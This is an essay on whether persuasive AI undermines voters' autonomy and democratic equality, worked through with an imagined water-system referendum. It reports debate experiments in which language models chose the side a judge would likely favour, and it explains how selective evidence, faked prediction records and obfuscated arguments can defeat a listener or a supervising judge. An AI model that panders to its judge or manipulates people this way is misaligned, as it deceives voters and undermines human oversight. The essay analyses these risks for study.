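McKenna cautions against comparing AI with an ideal that few people could reach, such as having a well-informed friend for every subject. He argues that it isn't irrational to change one's mind because an AI system has given good arguments, since this is a response to evidence. Learning about Libya from an AI system, for example, may be worse than having a long talk with a friend who is exceptionally well informed about it, but it may be much better than talking to a friend who knows nothing about Libya and invents things.

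Deference can also make a group less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. Suppose that 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, by a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. If all of them instead adopt the view of one friend who is right 90% of the time, each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. Real voters share newspapers and prejudices, so their mistakes are never fully independent, and the actual drop in the majority's accuracy would be smaller.

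The voter can have both accuracy and understanding because, as Matheson points out, a person can defer to an expert and also think the question through. His example is Carl, who accepts the scientific consensus on climate change and reads several books to understand it. Carl is bad at statistics and never sees how the data support the conclusion, but he learns what the competing positions are and what kinds of evidence bear on them. He may also learn something about his own limits. However, nobody would have time to do this for every question an AI system answers.

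### Conclusions that nobody can defend

John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that someone who "knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that". This standard is too strict for individuals, since most people can't state the best case against the germ theory of disease, yet they are not irrational to believe it. McKenna applies the point to a whole society in what he calls the Millian argument. People who can't defend a belief normally rely on others who can. If nobody can defend it, the belief becomes what Mill called a "dead dogma", which people repeat without knowing why it is true.

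One argument is that AI could leave a society with its conclusions and a few bullet points for each, but without the knowledge behind them and eventually without the ability to construct and assess arguments at all. Books and computers changed how people stored information, but somebody still had to read a large body of material to write a useful digest of it. An AI system can produce the digest when no person has read the material. The loss could happen even if every conclusion were true. A town might correctly believe that it should keep its water system in public hands, yet have nobody who could answer a clever person who argued otherwise.

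McKenna finds the future this argument describes easy to imagine but can't see the steps that would lead there. A technology that summarises information doesn't obviously make people stop examining information for themselves, or lose the ability to reflect on what they are told. He thinks the argument looks a bit alarmist without an account of how that would happen. But he has no doubt that such summaries are a massive change in how people relate to accumulated knowledge. He compares the change to the arrival of writing, whose consequences nobody at the time could have predicted.

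The argument is more plausible in a weaker form. Most residents have never understood water engineering, and the town has managed because a few engineers do. The town would be left with conclusions that nobody could defend only if those few lost their understanding. But an AI system that can summarise one side of a dispute can also write the case for the opposite side in seconds. This makes Mill's standard easier to meet than ever, so the danger depends on whether people still want to meet it.

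### How the habit of judging might fade

Several proposed mechanisms could supply the steps that McKenna finds missing. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that AI gets past people's vigilance without deceiving them. In a person, fluent speech on a difficult subject usually indicates study, and patient help usually indicates goodwill. An AI system can easily produce fluent, helpful text, whether or not the text is true. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals", because the system really has them but they don't indicate what they would in a person. An assistant also lacks the obvious self-interest, such as a commission, that puts people on their guard with a salesman. Vigilant listeners look for reasons to doubt an answer, and if they find none, they may accept it by default.

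Maynard presents this as a hypothesis, and the persuasion experiments support it only in part. Listeners in the 2026 contest between AI systems and human experts hardly noticed false claims. Fluency could have switched off their vigilance, but a lack of time to check would also explain this. The slowed AI systems presumably wrote as fluently as the fast ones, yet did no better than coached debaters, so fluency alone doesn't explain AI's lead. In the election experiments, people changed their views even though they knew the model was trying to persuade them.

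Maynard also speculates that cognitively sophisticated users may be more vulnerable. The available evidence weakly suggests the opposite, since the AI systems had a smaller lead over human persuaders among listeners who knew more about the issue. But people can know a lot about one policy without being sophisticated in general, so this evidence is inconclusive. Maynard acknowledges that much vigilance is learned. People came to distrust advertising over the twentieth century, and they may become similarly cautious about fluent AI answers.

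Habitual deference could weaken autonomy even in people whose vigilance works. Someone who checks an assistant's first 20 answers and finds them all correct has good reason to check fewer of the next 20. If the answers later get worse, she may not notice. In the experiment with AI advisers described earlier, participants who never learned the correct answers followed the consistently wrong adviser more often than the consistently right one. Their deference was not the kind that Zagzebski defends, because it didn't follow reliability. The experiment covered only five questions in a row, so it is evidence about how people trust without feedback rather than about habits that form over months.

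A person may also lose the skill of arguing because she no longer practises it. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) list "cognitive offloading", handing mental work to a tool, among three mechanisms by which AI could make whole societies worse at reasoning. They think AI enables offloading in a way that earlier technologies did not, and that this risks cognitive decline. The other two mechanisms are persuasion and feedback loops, in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output until the range of ideas narrows. Yang and colleagues expect the three to reinforce one another. For instance, a person who seldom builds an argument herself would be easier to persuade, and she would have fewer opponents to practise on if everyone around her had the same few ideas.

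Showing that AI causes loss of skill requires comparing people who have argued with AI's help for some months with similar people who haven't, when both groups argue unaided. Evidence that people do less of the work while using AI isn't enough, because a resident who has an AI system write her speech for a town meeting may argue as well as ever the following week. How people use the AI probably matters too. The elite debaters who had eight hours of AI coaching trained against the system rather than letting it argue for them, and eight hours is far too short to reveal a gradual decline.

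### Better reasoning as a gain in autonomy

AI help might instead make people more autonomous. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Autonomy and Enhancement*, make a similar argument about biomedical enhancement, such as drugs or genetic changes that improve thinking. Some philosophers think autonomy is harmony between a person's desires and her higher-order desires about which desires to have, others that it is competence and independence of mind, and others that it is following a unified plan of life. Schaefer and colleagues argue that reasoning contributes to autonomy on all these views. An addict has to recognise that her craving conflicts with her wish to be free of it, and a person with a plan of life has to work out what it requires. Improving logical competence, comprehension and critical analysis should therefore usually increase autonomy.

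Schaefer and colleagues support this with examples of lost autonomy. Brainwashing, manipulation and deception all work by impairing a person's beliefs or reasoning, so someone who reasons better should resist them better. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines because others in the room had done so. They cite later studies in which more intelligent people conformed less. They know of no similar studies on deception, but expect the same pattern.

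Better reasoning could sometimes reduce autonomy. A person might deliberate so much that she never decides, or use her improved reasoning to build a more elaborate system on false beliefs. Schaefer and colleagues accept both possibilities but consider them exceptions. They respond to the worry about indecision by arguing that few people would become more autonomous by reasoning worse, and that good reasoning includes knowing when to stop. They also argue that the worry about false beliefs would count equally against education.

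Schaefer and colleagues' argument doesn't automatically transfer to AI. Education, and any drug that worked as they describe, would improve a person's own reasoning, whereas an AI system may improve only her conclusions. They write that people can better claim their ideas as their own the more they engage directly with a problem instead of relying on others' perspectives. The voter who adopts all her friend's conclusions becomes more accurate without working through the problems herself. Lewis's distinction also applies, because a person might gain the capacity to reason better and never exercise it.

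Carter and Pritchard's *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement* proposes a more suitable standard, which understands cognitive enhancement in terms of what a person achieves with her mind rather than how much knowledge she accumulates. In a separate paper, Carter argues that some enhancements conflict with intellectual self-direction, while others, even extreme ones, may be part of what makes a person intellectually autonomous. So heavy reliance on a machine doesn't settle whether someone is intellectually autonomous. Her consent doesn't settle it either. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that biomedical techniques which change people's attitudes by bypassing their reasoning undermine self-determination even with consent, because the person becomes a "passive recipient".

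Suppose the voter asks an AI assistant for the three strongest objections to the water plan, looks up the figures behind each, and finds that one of them rests on a forecast from before the last drought. She then asks how the plan's supporters would reply, and makes up her mind. Although she has used the assistant heavily, she has probably thought more for herself than she would have without it. If she had asked only how to vote, she might have received the same answer and learned nothing. One test of whether she thought for herself is whether she would have noticed a faulty argument, as a student who understands Euclid's proof would notice a faulty step.

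Her own AI assistant could also strengthen the outside conditions for her autonomy. In the imaginary referendum, the plan's opponents have no AI help, so she has nobody to test the campaign's claims against. A capable assistant could help her test them at any hour. But if she leases it from the company that supplies the campaign's system, its advice may not be independent of the campaign.

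## What a listener can check when the speaker reasons far better

A voter who can't count on an independent assistant still has her own judgement, but careful reasoning may not be enough to protect her. Economists have studied the extreme case of a listener who never makes a mistake in reasoning, and a persuader who controls what evidence this listener gets can still influence her.

### A judge who makes no mistakes

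*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who only wants to decide correctly. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge will convict if the evidence raises her estimate to 0.5 or more. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing things like which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law makes him report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why, and she revises her belief exactly as probability theory requires.

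If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he orders a test that always shows whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts 30% of the time. He does best with a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the test points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. A defendant with that result has a 30/60, or 0.5, probability of being guilty, and the judge convicts. She therefore convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, although she knows 70 are innocent.

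No test could produce more convictions than this. The judge's estimates after the test must average 0.3, the same as her estimate before it, because if she could expect the result to raise her estimate, she should have raised it already. If her estimate ends up at 0.5 or more in a share *q* of cases, then 0.5*q* can't exceed 0.3, so *q* can't exceed 0.6.

The judge's good reasoning protects her from becoming less accurate. She is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, or 70% of the time, but she would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone. It would help her much more if she could commit in advance to a stricter standard, such as convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor's best test would then wrongly indicate guilt for one innocent defendant in 21, because a less accurate test would win him no convictions.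 She would convict about 33 defendants in 100 and be right about 97% of the time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can gain in this way roughly whenever the listener wouldn't already do what he wants and a slight change in her belief wouldn't alter what she does. Firm opponents of the water plan fit this description, because a vote is either yes or no. The campaigners could pay for a trial of the automated authority in a district with new pipes, where it would probably work even if it was going to fail elsewhere. They could publish every result, and voters who knew why the campaigners had chosen that district might still reasonably change sides.

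The judge in the model has an easier task than a voter. She considers only two possibilities, guilty and innocent, so she can calculate how much weight to give a test result. An online discussion also called *Bayesian persuasion* applies the model to persuasive AI, and one objection raised there is that listing the possible states of the world would be practically impossible for most questions. In the model, the prosecutor also may not conceal or distort a result once he has it.

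### Evidence that someone has selected

Without that rule, a persuader can do far more. Suppose 20 independent studies have tested whether the plan would lower water bills, and each has a 60% chance of being right. Eight found that it would and 12 found that it wouldn't. The campaign's AI system shows a voter only the eight favourable studies, and she doesn't know the others exist.

She starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. A study is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to be favourable if the plan would lower bills as if it wouldn't, so each favourable study multiplies her odds by 1.5. Eight of them raise her odds to 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, and her probability to 25.6/26.6, or about 96%. If she had seen all 20 studies, the 12 unfavourable ones would each have divided her odds by 1.5, leaving them at 1.5⁸/1.5¹², or about 0.198. Her probability would then have been 0.198/1.198, or about 16%.

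Her arithmetic and all eight studies she has read are correct, so checking the studies' methods would reveal nothing wrong. She needs to know how many studies the campaign found. If she learned that it had found 20 and shown her every favourable one, she could infer that the other 12 were unfavourable and correct her estimate to 16%. If it had found only ten, the same eight would justify an estimate of about 92%.

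A persuader who can search hundreds of studies will find eight favourable ones whether the claim is true or false, so seeing them should leave the voter's confidence in the claim at 50%. AI makes such searches easy. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests, as a hunch, that AI persuasion often won't need explicit lies because it can highlight some evidence and ignore the rest. The voter can't detect this selection by examining what the system shows her, whether or not it wrongs her.

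General suspicion can also mislead a listener. If only eight studies exist and all eight favour the plan, a voter who assumes that someone has hidden other studies will stay near 50% when she should be at 96%. She needs to know something about the speaker to judge how suspicious to be.

### Judging the speaker instead

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. John Hardwig, the defender of deference discussed earlier, had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds to think those reasons are better than the rival's. He lists five sources of such grounds: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and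 their track records.

The arguments are the easiest sign of expertise to imitate. Goldman thinks that a novice who can't follow them can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest mastery, although he warns that well-coached witnesses can give them too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks this test fails even among human speakers, because well-prepared debaters will outperform genuine experts who aren't skilled debaters. An AI system that replies instantly and at length to every objection will look like the better expert on whichever side it argues.

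Agreement from other experts is evidence for a claim only if they might have disagreed had the claim been false. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Hearing her opinion should raise a voter's confidence in her answer from 50% to 70%, and if an equally reliable adviser independently agrees, it should rise to 84%. But if the second adviser merely repeats the first, the voter should stay at 70%, however many others do the same. Goldman calls such people "non-discriminating" reflectors because they are just as likely to follow the first adviser when she is wrong as when she is right. A thousand online accounts running on one supplier's model would likewise provide almost no more evidence than one of them.

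Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is open to some doubt for human followers, because a sensible person's choice of adviser may be evidence that the adviser is good. But copies of an AI model haven't chosen whom to follow, so this reason for doubt doesn't apply to them. Levy adds a practical difficulty. Scientists constantly and properly rely on one another, and a novice doesn't know the field well enough to tell healthy reliance from groupthink.

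Credentials are harder to fake if the voter can check them without the campaign's help, for example by asking the university that awarded a degree. But the system could still quote one real professor who supports the plan and leave out a dozen who don't, which is the same problem as with the 20 studies.

A speaker's interests are often easier to discover than their expertise. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A voter who learned that the supplier hoped to run the automated authority would have good reason to trust its system less. She still wouldn't know whether the plan was good, and checking interests can't help her choose between sides if both have something to gain.

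Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. An ordinary person in 2001 couldn't tell whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether one occurs. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person knows something about eclipses.

A system that talks to voters privately can fake even a record of correct predictions. Suppose it tells half of the town's 100,000 voters that an event will happen and the other half that it won't. It then continues only with those who heard the correct prediction, and divides them in half again for the next event. After five events, 3,125 voters have seen it make five correct predictions and no wrong ones, although it had no information about any of the events. A public record of all its predictions would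 expose the trick, but wouldn't help voters judge the forecasts that matter most in the referendum, which are about how the authority will behave in a drought.

Levy concludes that people can use Goldman's tests to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, but not to establish whom to trust in the first place. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong sources will consult them about the new speaker's credentials and biases, and may end up more confidently wrong. Levy thinks philosophers should stop looking for tests that would help a novice in this position and try to promote better trust instead.

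### Refusing to be moved

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a more drastic defence, which is to stop trying to assess arguments he knows he would judge badly. The name alludes to experiments in which animals stopped trying to escape after repeated failures. A friend had complained that most people lack the skill of accepting a valid argument's conclusion even when they don't like it. Alexander agreed, but decided that giving people this skill would be a terrible idea. He thinks he could easily out-argue an average uneducated person, and he knows that writers of eccentric ancient histories could do the same to him. If one of them offers him a new theory of the Bronze Age, he will say that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind at all.

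A listener is right to disregard convincing arguments on subjects where false arguments convince him as often as true ones, because being convinced is then no evidence that an argument is true. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge is in a similar position, since she would have been right just as often if she had ignored the prosecutor's investigation.

But a listener who refuses every argument she can't fault keeps all her mistakes. Suppose she is right on 60 of 100 disputed questions, and on each question a system gives her an argument for one side that she can't fault. If a coin toss chose the sides, accepting every argument would leave her right on about 50, so she should refuse. If the system argues for the correct side 80 times, accepting every argument would leave her right on 80, which is 20 more than if she refused. She can't tell which situation she is in from the quality of the arguments.

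Refusal also gives an advantage to whatever she heard first. The slaveholder's son in the earlier example would have stayed loyal to slavery. If every voter in the town adopted the policy, the water plan would lose by 55,000 votes to 45,000 whatever its merits. People may also apply the policy selectively, accepting arguments they like and calling the others too clever to trust. A milder policy is to treat a convincing argument as a reason to look for independent evidence, and to wait for that evidence before changing one's mind. This works well for questions about the Bronze Age, which most people never have to act on, but less well for a referendum, because voters must decide by a fixed date, whether or not they have found the evidence.

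### When a convincing argument stops being evidence

Alexander's defence is a policy for subjects where a person knows she is weak. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that a similar reason for such a policy could come to apply to everyone. It predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and considers it plausible that such AI won't be reliably truthful. If highly persuasive AI-generated arguments become common, the paper claims, they will undermine people's justification for beliefs they form through argument, because they will be a pervasive source of undercutting defeaters (reasons to doubt that the grounds for a belief support it). The paper also expects such AI to intensify motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments for what they already want to believe.

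Unreliable AI arguments could also weaken a listener's grounds for trusting arguments written by people. Suppose a voter can find no fault in 100 arguments, 80 of which have true conclusions. AI systems then add 400 that seem equally good to her, but only half of these have true conclusions. Now 280 of the 500 arguments, or 56%, have true conclusions. If she can't tell which arguments came from AI, she should lower her confidence in all of them to 56%, including those that careful people wrote, even though she has learned nothing against any particular conclusion.

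This result depends heavily on the AI being unreliable. If 90% of the added arguments had true conclusions, so would 440 of the 500 overall, and she should become more confident in arguments generally. The damage would also be smaller if she could tell the sources apart, because she could then discount the AI's arguments and still trust a neighbour's.

McKenna replies to a related objection, that it is irrational, or at least less rational, to let AI change one's mind. He accepts that people often have to judge an argument by its source, since they can't check the data it relies on. AI systems invent things and absorb errors from their training, but people also lie, make mistakes and obscure the truth. McKenna therefore thinks the objection fails unless there is reason to believe AI is typically much less reliable than people. He sets aside malicious uses and considers AI that offers genuine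 reasons.

This is a good reply to anyone who objects only that AI makes mistakes, but a weaker reply to the argument about undercutting, because two sources can make equally many mistakes and still differ in how easily a listener can catch them. Suppose a person and an AI system each produce 100 arguments, 70 of them with true conclusions. A listener finds 50 of the person's arguments with true conclusions convincing, and 10 of those with false conclusions, so 83% of the arguments that convince her have true conclusions. She finds all 100 of the AI's arguments convincing, so the figure for the AI is only 70%. The AI is as reliable as the person, but her assessment of its arguments doesn't help her tell which conclusions are true.

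There is limited evidence on whether AI is like this. The experiments with advisers described earlier suggest that being convinced by AI may be a weaker sign of truth than being convinced by a person. But they used reasoning questions, and it is hard to know how far the result extends to arguments about public policy. McKenna could also point out that advertisers and propagandists have long produced skilful, unreliable arguments, and most people still think a good argument is a reason to believe something. The 2026 paper's conclusion therefore depends on how common unreliable AI arguments become and how often people meet them without knowing where they came from.

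### Adding a rival speaker

A listener may not need to find the flaw herself if someone else has an interest in showing it to her, but that person can only point out omissions he knows about. An opponent of the water plan could tell the voter about the 12 studies the campaign left out. If he found them all, she would end up at 16%, just as if she had read all 20, but if he found only four, she would still be at about 84%.

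AI safety researchers have studied a formal version of this idea, called debate, as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the original 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, two equally capable AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a person or weaker model judges which is right. The method assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

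*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier tests of this assumption. Experiments on reading-comprehension questions in 2022 suggested that short debates without full access to the text may not improve judges' accuracy. In a 2023 experiment the debaters could read the text, and judges were more accurate with debate than with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that training or selecting the debaters to be more persuasive helped further. This suggests that greater skill can help the side with the right answer more than the other side. But those experiments used questions with known answers, which many of the questions in a referendum lack.

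Carro and colleagues tested debate on questions of that kind. They asked four models 300 questions about moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion, five times each: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They treated a model's most frequent answer as its prior belief, and kept only the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. Each pair of models then debated, with three turns of about 200 words per side, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. In half of the formats both sides wrote at the same time, and in the other half the second debater could read the first one's latest argument before replying.

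The models were more persuasive when they defended the answers they had given beforehand, which fits the assumption behind debate. However, the judge was also a language model and may have leaned towards the same answers from the start, which would have made them easier to defend. When GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those *against* the model's earlier answer as better, especially in clarity and relevance.

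Two other results suggest limits on how much a rival can help. Before some debates, the researchers told each model that the judge would probably disagree with its earlier answer, and let it choose a side. The models tended to choose the side the judge was likely to favor. If rival systems did this with voters, each voter might hear two speakers competing to agree with her. When debaters took turns, the second also had a significant advantage, so a voter's decision might depend partly on which campaign wrote to her last.

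A long argument can also contain an error that is hard to find. Suppose the campaign's system supports the plan with 100 calculations, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, and the conclusion depends on all of them. The chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, yet any step the voter checks will almost certainly be correct. A rival might know from other towns' experience that the conclusion is probably false but be unable to find the mistake. If he tells the voter that one of the steps must be wrong but he can't say which, he will sound as if he has lost the debate, and a dishonest rival could say the same about a sound argument.

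Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues mention a 2025 debate method by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues that aims to reduce it. One AI system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each is to be true. This shifts some of the work from finding a mistake to judging how much confidence each step deserves. The discussion of powerful misaligned AI raises the more basic doubt that a rival system might not be able to catch the other's lies at all, even if the two aren't colluding.

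### Honest and mistaken

All these persuaders were arguing for a side. But a system could be both persuasive and wrong even if its developer sincerely wants it to help people find the right answer and nobody leases it to campaign for anything. People would find the error hardest to discover on moral questions.

To improve a system's moral reasoning, a developer might train it on philosophers' grades of its arguments. The grades would reward arguments that philosophers find convincing, so the system could become better at convincing philosophers without becoming better at ethics. The developer could check forecasts of water prices against the actual prices later, but there is no similar check for ethics. The developer could ask for proofs instead, but a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and people who disagree about ethics often disagree about the premises.

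Suppose the system advises the town to cut off water first wherever doing so causes the least total hardship, even if the same few thousand people go without in every drought. Its argument convinces nearly everyone, but the advice may still be wrong, because those people may have an equal claim to water. The next drought would show whether the system had predicted the hardship correctly, but not whether the rule was fair.

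Goldman's tests give the voter little help. The system has no client whose interests she could discover, and no track record on moral questions that she could check without relying on her own moral views. Other AI systems may agree with it, but if their developers used similar texts and similar graders, their agreement is little extra evidence that it is right. Human philosophers can also be persuasive and wrong, but their readers usually meet defenders of several moral theories. An assistant that a whole town consults could lead everyone to the same mistake at once.

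Philosophers, perhaps with AI's help, might develop a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning good. People could then use it to check a system's arguments, much as mathematicians check proofs. But there may be no such theory to find, and even if there is, people might reject it if it doesn't support the moral beliefs they already hold.

Developers could also try to train systems to be less persuasive when they are wrong, by penalising a system whenever it convinces people of something provably false. They would hope that this made the system more careful about moral questions too, but it might learn to avoid only the kinds of falsehood that its developers can check.

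## The case that persuasion remains democratic

A voter who can't check most of what the town's AI system tells her may still have no complaint as a citizen. Democracies don't make people prove that they can judge arguments before they vote, or require campaigners to argue only as well as their audience can. Several good arguments support treating the twenty residents' campaign as ordinary politics, but the strength of each depends on whether the plan's opponents have an equally good system and on who supplies it.

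### The power to say no

The simplest defence is that the residents campaigning for the automated authority can't install it themselves. They need a majority of voters to choose yes in a secret ballot, whereas a mayor could hand over the water system by decree without anyone's agreement. Voters can also change their minds and elect a council that takes the system back, so the campaigners would have to keep people persuaded.

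This power protects people less if someone has already shaped what they want. *On Democratic Equality* describes two ways social and economic inequality affects political equality. Dominant groups can use their resources directly in politics, and they can also shape other people's views, values and preferences through their status and their influence on education and culture. A secret ballot defends well against bribes and threats, but a voter won't use it to reject something she has come to want. Suppose residents have asked the same AI assistant about their bills for ten years, and it has always described public ownership as outdated. By the referendum, most of them might favour the plan without anyone having campaigned for it.

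A defender can reply that parents, schools and newspapers shape everyone's preferences, and that if this were enough to discredit a vote, no election would be valid. On this view, persuasion remains democratic as long as people can still meet opposing views and reconsider. This reply works well for decisions that a later vote can undo. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of a conversation's effect disappears within a year, so many voters whom an AI system had talked into a bad plan would probably have second thoughts. But if the plan commits a town to a thirty-year contract, those voters will reconsider too late to reverse it.

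### Impact and influence

Another defence is that people have never been equally persuasive, and democracy doesn't require them to be. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a citizen's impact from her influence. Her impact is the difference she can make on her own by voting, while her influence also includes the difference she can make by leading others to vote as she does. If a popular doctor persuades 500 neighbours to vote for a plan, she has the same impact as a hermit who votes against it, but far more influence.

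Dworkin thought that equal influence was a bad ideal. Equal influence between officials and citizens would require something like senators always voting as most of their constituents wished, so that a senator's own opinion counted no more than anyone else's. But most people want officials to lead on at least some questions, such as capital punishment, where popularity doesn't settle what is right. Equal influence among citizens would require people to hold back once they had used up their share. Someone who believes that a plan will leave poor districts without water can't sincerely campaign against it while taking care not to convince too many people. Dworkin called campaigning under such a limit a "pointless minuet of deference".

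In 2000, the philosopher David Estlund rejected equal influence for a different reason: it ignores the quality of the resulting decisions. A rule that allowed each campaign only one leaflet might make influence more equal but leave voters knowing less about the plan. Estlund's approach doesn't require anyone to decide which citizens are wiser, so it doesn't by itself justify giving extra votes to the more able.

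Dworkin thought democracy required more than equal votes. He considered equal impact "not demanding enough", because two people have the same impact even if a censor silences one of them, or if one owns a newspaper and the other can't afford a copy. He objected to the political influence of a Rockefeller only because it comes from an unjust share of wealth. He rejected the broader objection that nobody should have so much more influence than others, whatever its source. He saw nothing wrong with some people gaining more influence in a society that distributed wealth fairly, whether by spending more of their share on campaigns, studying until others sought their advice, or living so admirably that others trusted them.

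On this view, it matters how the twenty residents got their AI system. If they are no richer than their neighbours and gave up holidays to pay for it, they resemble Dworkin's keen campaigners. If they could afford it only because they profited from an unjust distribution of property, their influence extends that injustice into politics.

John Rawls's well-known argument for asking more of a democracy distinguishes a liberty from its worth to the person who has it. Everyone in the town may be free to lease an AI system, but this freedom is worth little to people who can't pay for one. Rawls accepted that most liberties would be worth more to some people than to others. He thought it would be divisive, for example, for society to give extra resources to people whose religion requires long pilgrimages so that their religious freedom was worth as much as other people's. But he made an exception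 for the political liberties, whose worth he thought should be roughly equal whatever a person's social or economic position. He called this guarantee their "fair value".

Rawls's reason was that the political process has limited space, so people with greater means can combine to shut out people with less. Space is still limited when AI can write as much as anyone wants, because voters can only read so much. Someone who has spent two evenings discussing water prices with the supporters' system may have no patience left for a volunteer from the other side, even one with the better case.

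The defence can partly answer this objection, because fair value means a fair opportunity to influence the result, not equal influence. Rawls and Dworkin could both accept a champion debater who volunteers for one side, but could object if only rich campaigns could afford to hire one. The defence therefore answers the complaint that AI makes some people more persuasive than others, but not the complaint that the plan's opponents never had a fair chance to use AI.

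Dworkin's view also sets a limit on persuasion that is unrelated to money. He compared democratic citizens to members of an orchestra, who share the credit or blame for what they do together, but he insisted that each citizen should act on convictions she has formed herself, however much others have influenced her. A persuader who could give people any conviction he liked would damage this kind of democracy even if he had acquired his ability fairly. The experiments described earlier suggest that present systems are well short of having that ability.

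### Rivals who answer each other

Democracies already rely on rival persuaders to correct each other, and the plan's opponents could lease an AI system too. If it were as good as the supporters' system, neither campaign would be more persuasive than the other, though both systems would still argue far better than the voter. She would at least hear about some of the studies that one side had left out.

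Habermas's account of free discussion suggests that this might not be enough, because he also expected speakers to mean what they say. Two leased AI systems arguing against each other would swap sides if their clients did. McKenna compares persuasive AI to the Greek sophists for this reason, and calls both "arguers for hire". A human persuader usually has some of what he calls "skin in the game", because she is committed either to the truth of what she says or to appearing to believe it.

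But McKenna doubts that a lack of commitment is always a fault, because people with something at stake also have a reason to lie. A landowner whose property would gain value under the plan may be committed to it and less trustworthy as a result. Barristers also argue for hire, and few people think a trial would be fairer if only one side had a barrister.

Habermas's condition that everyone may take part is harder to meet. If two AI systems conduct most of the argument, a resident who speaks for herself is free to join in but may find that nobody waits for her to respond. She could get help from AI, but then her neighbours might hear less of what she thinks. Rivalry between the systems can protect her as a listener without giving her much of a part in the discussion. No real election has met Habermas's conditions, though, and most residents say little in public during ordinary campaigns. The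 objection is therefore strongest where AI replaces discussions that residents used to have with each other, such as meetings and arguments at work.

Rivalry could also make people harder to persuade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which surveys the problems that very rapid AI progress might cause, suggests that people may become more stubborn once they know that AI can argue well for any view. Voters may also struggle to choose between conflicting advice from AI systems, even if most of it is accurate, and fall back on what they thought before the campaign. The paper still expects AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive, partly because AI can also check facts and make forecasts. If it is right, the defence should rest on more than two campaign systems arguing with each other, because voters also need help judging between them.

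### What cheap advocacy can buy

AI persuasion might even improve democracy. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it could leave citizens better informed, because it seems to work by supplying a lot of information. It could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. The researchers paid professional canvassers a generous £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. Even at a tenth of that rate, a poor campaign couldn't afford many thousands of conversations, but an AI system can write its side of each one for very little.

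Whether AI leaves citizens better informed depends on the model and on what it replaces. Some models in the experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, so AI could be an improvement without being very good. A voter gains if a fairly accurate system replaces a dishonest leaflet, but probably loses if it replaces a conversation with a neighbour who has repaired the town's pumps for thirty years. She may also be unable to absorb the many claims an AI makes, or to tell which matter most.

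Cheap AI may not help poor campaigns compete with rich ones either. Rich campaigns can use it too, and could replace the professionals they now employ with something more persuasive. More importantly, AI makes arguments cheaper to produce but doesn't give a campaign an audience for them.

The imaginary town's referendum began with 55% of voters opposed to the plan, but AI might seem more likely to decide a closer contest. Suppose instead that 52,000 voters oppose the plan, 48,000 favour it, and everyone votes. The plan needs 50,001 votes, so the campaign must win over 2,001 opponents. The number of opponents it must talk to is 2,001 divided by the share who changed sides in the experiments.

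| Persuader | Opponents who change sides | Conversations needed | Share of all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 48% | 4,169 | 8.0% |
| Human group with the highest rate | 34% | 5,886 | 11.3% |
| Human group with the lowest rate | 24% | 8,338 | 16.0% |

The plan's supporters could therefore win without AI if about one opponent in six would talk to them. At 14 minutes per conversation, twenty people working eight hours a day would need about 9 to 13 days. AI's ability to hold thousands of conversations at once isn't essential in a town this size. It would matter much more in a country of 50 million voters with the same split, because a thousand canvassers would need roughly three to four months.

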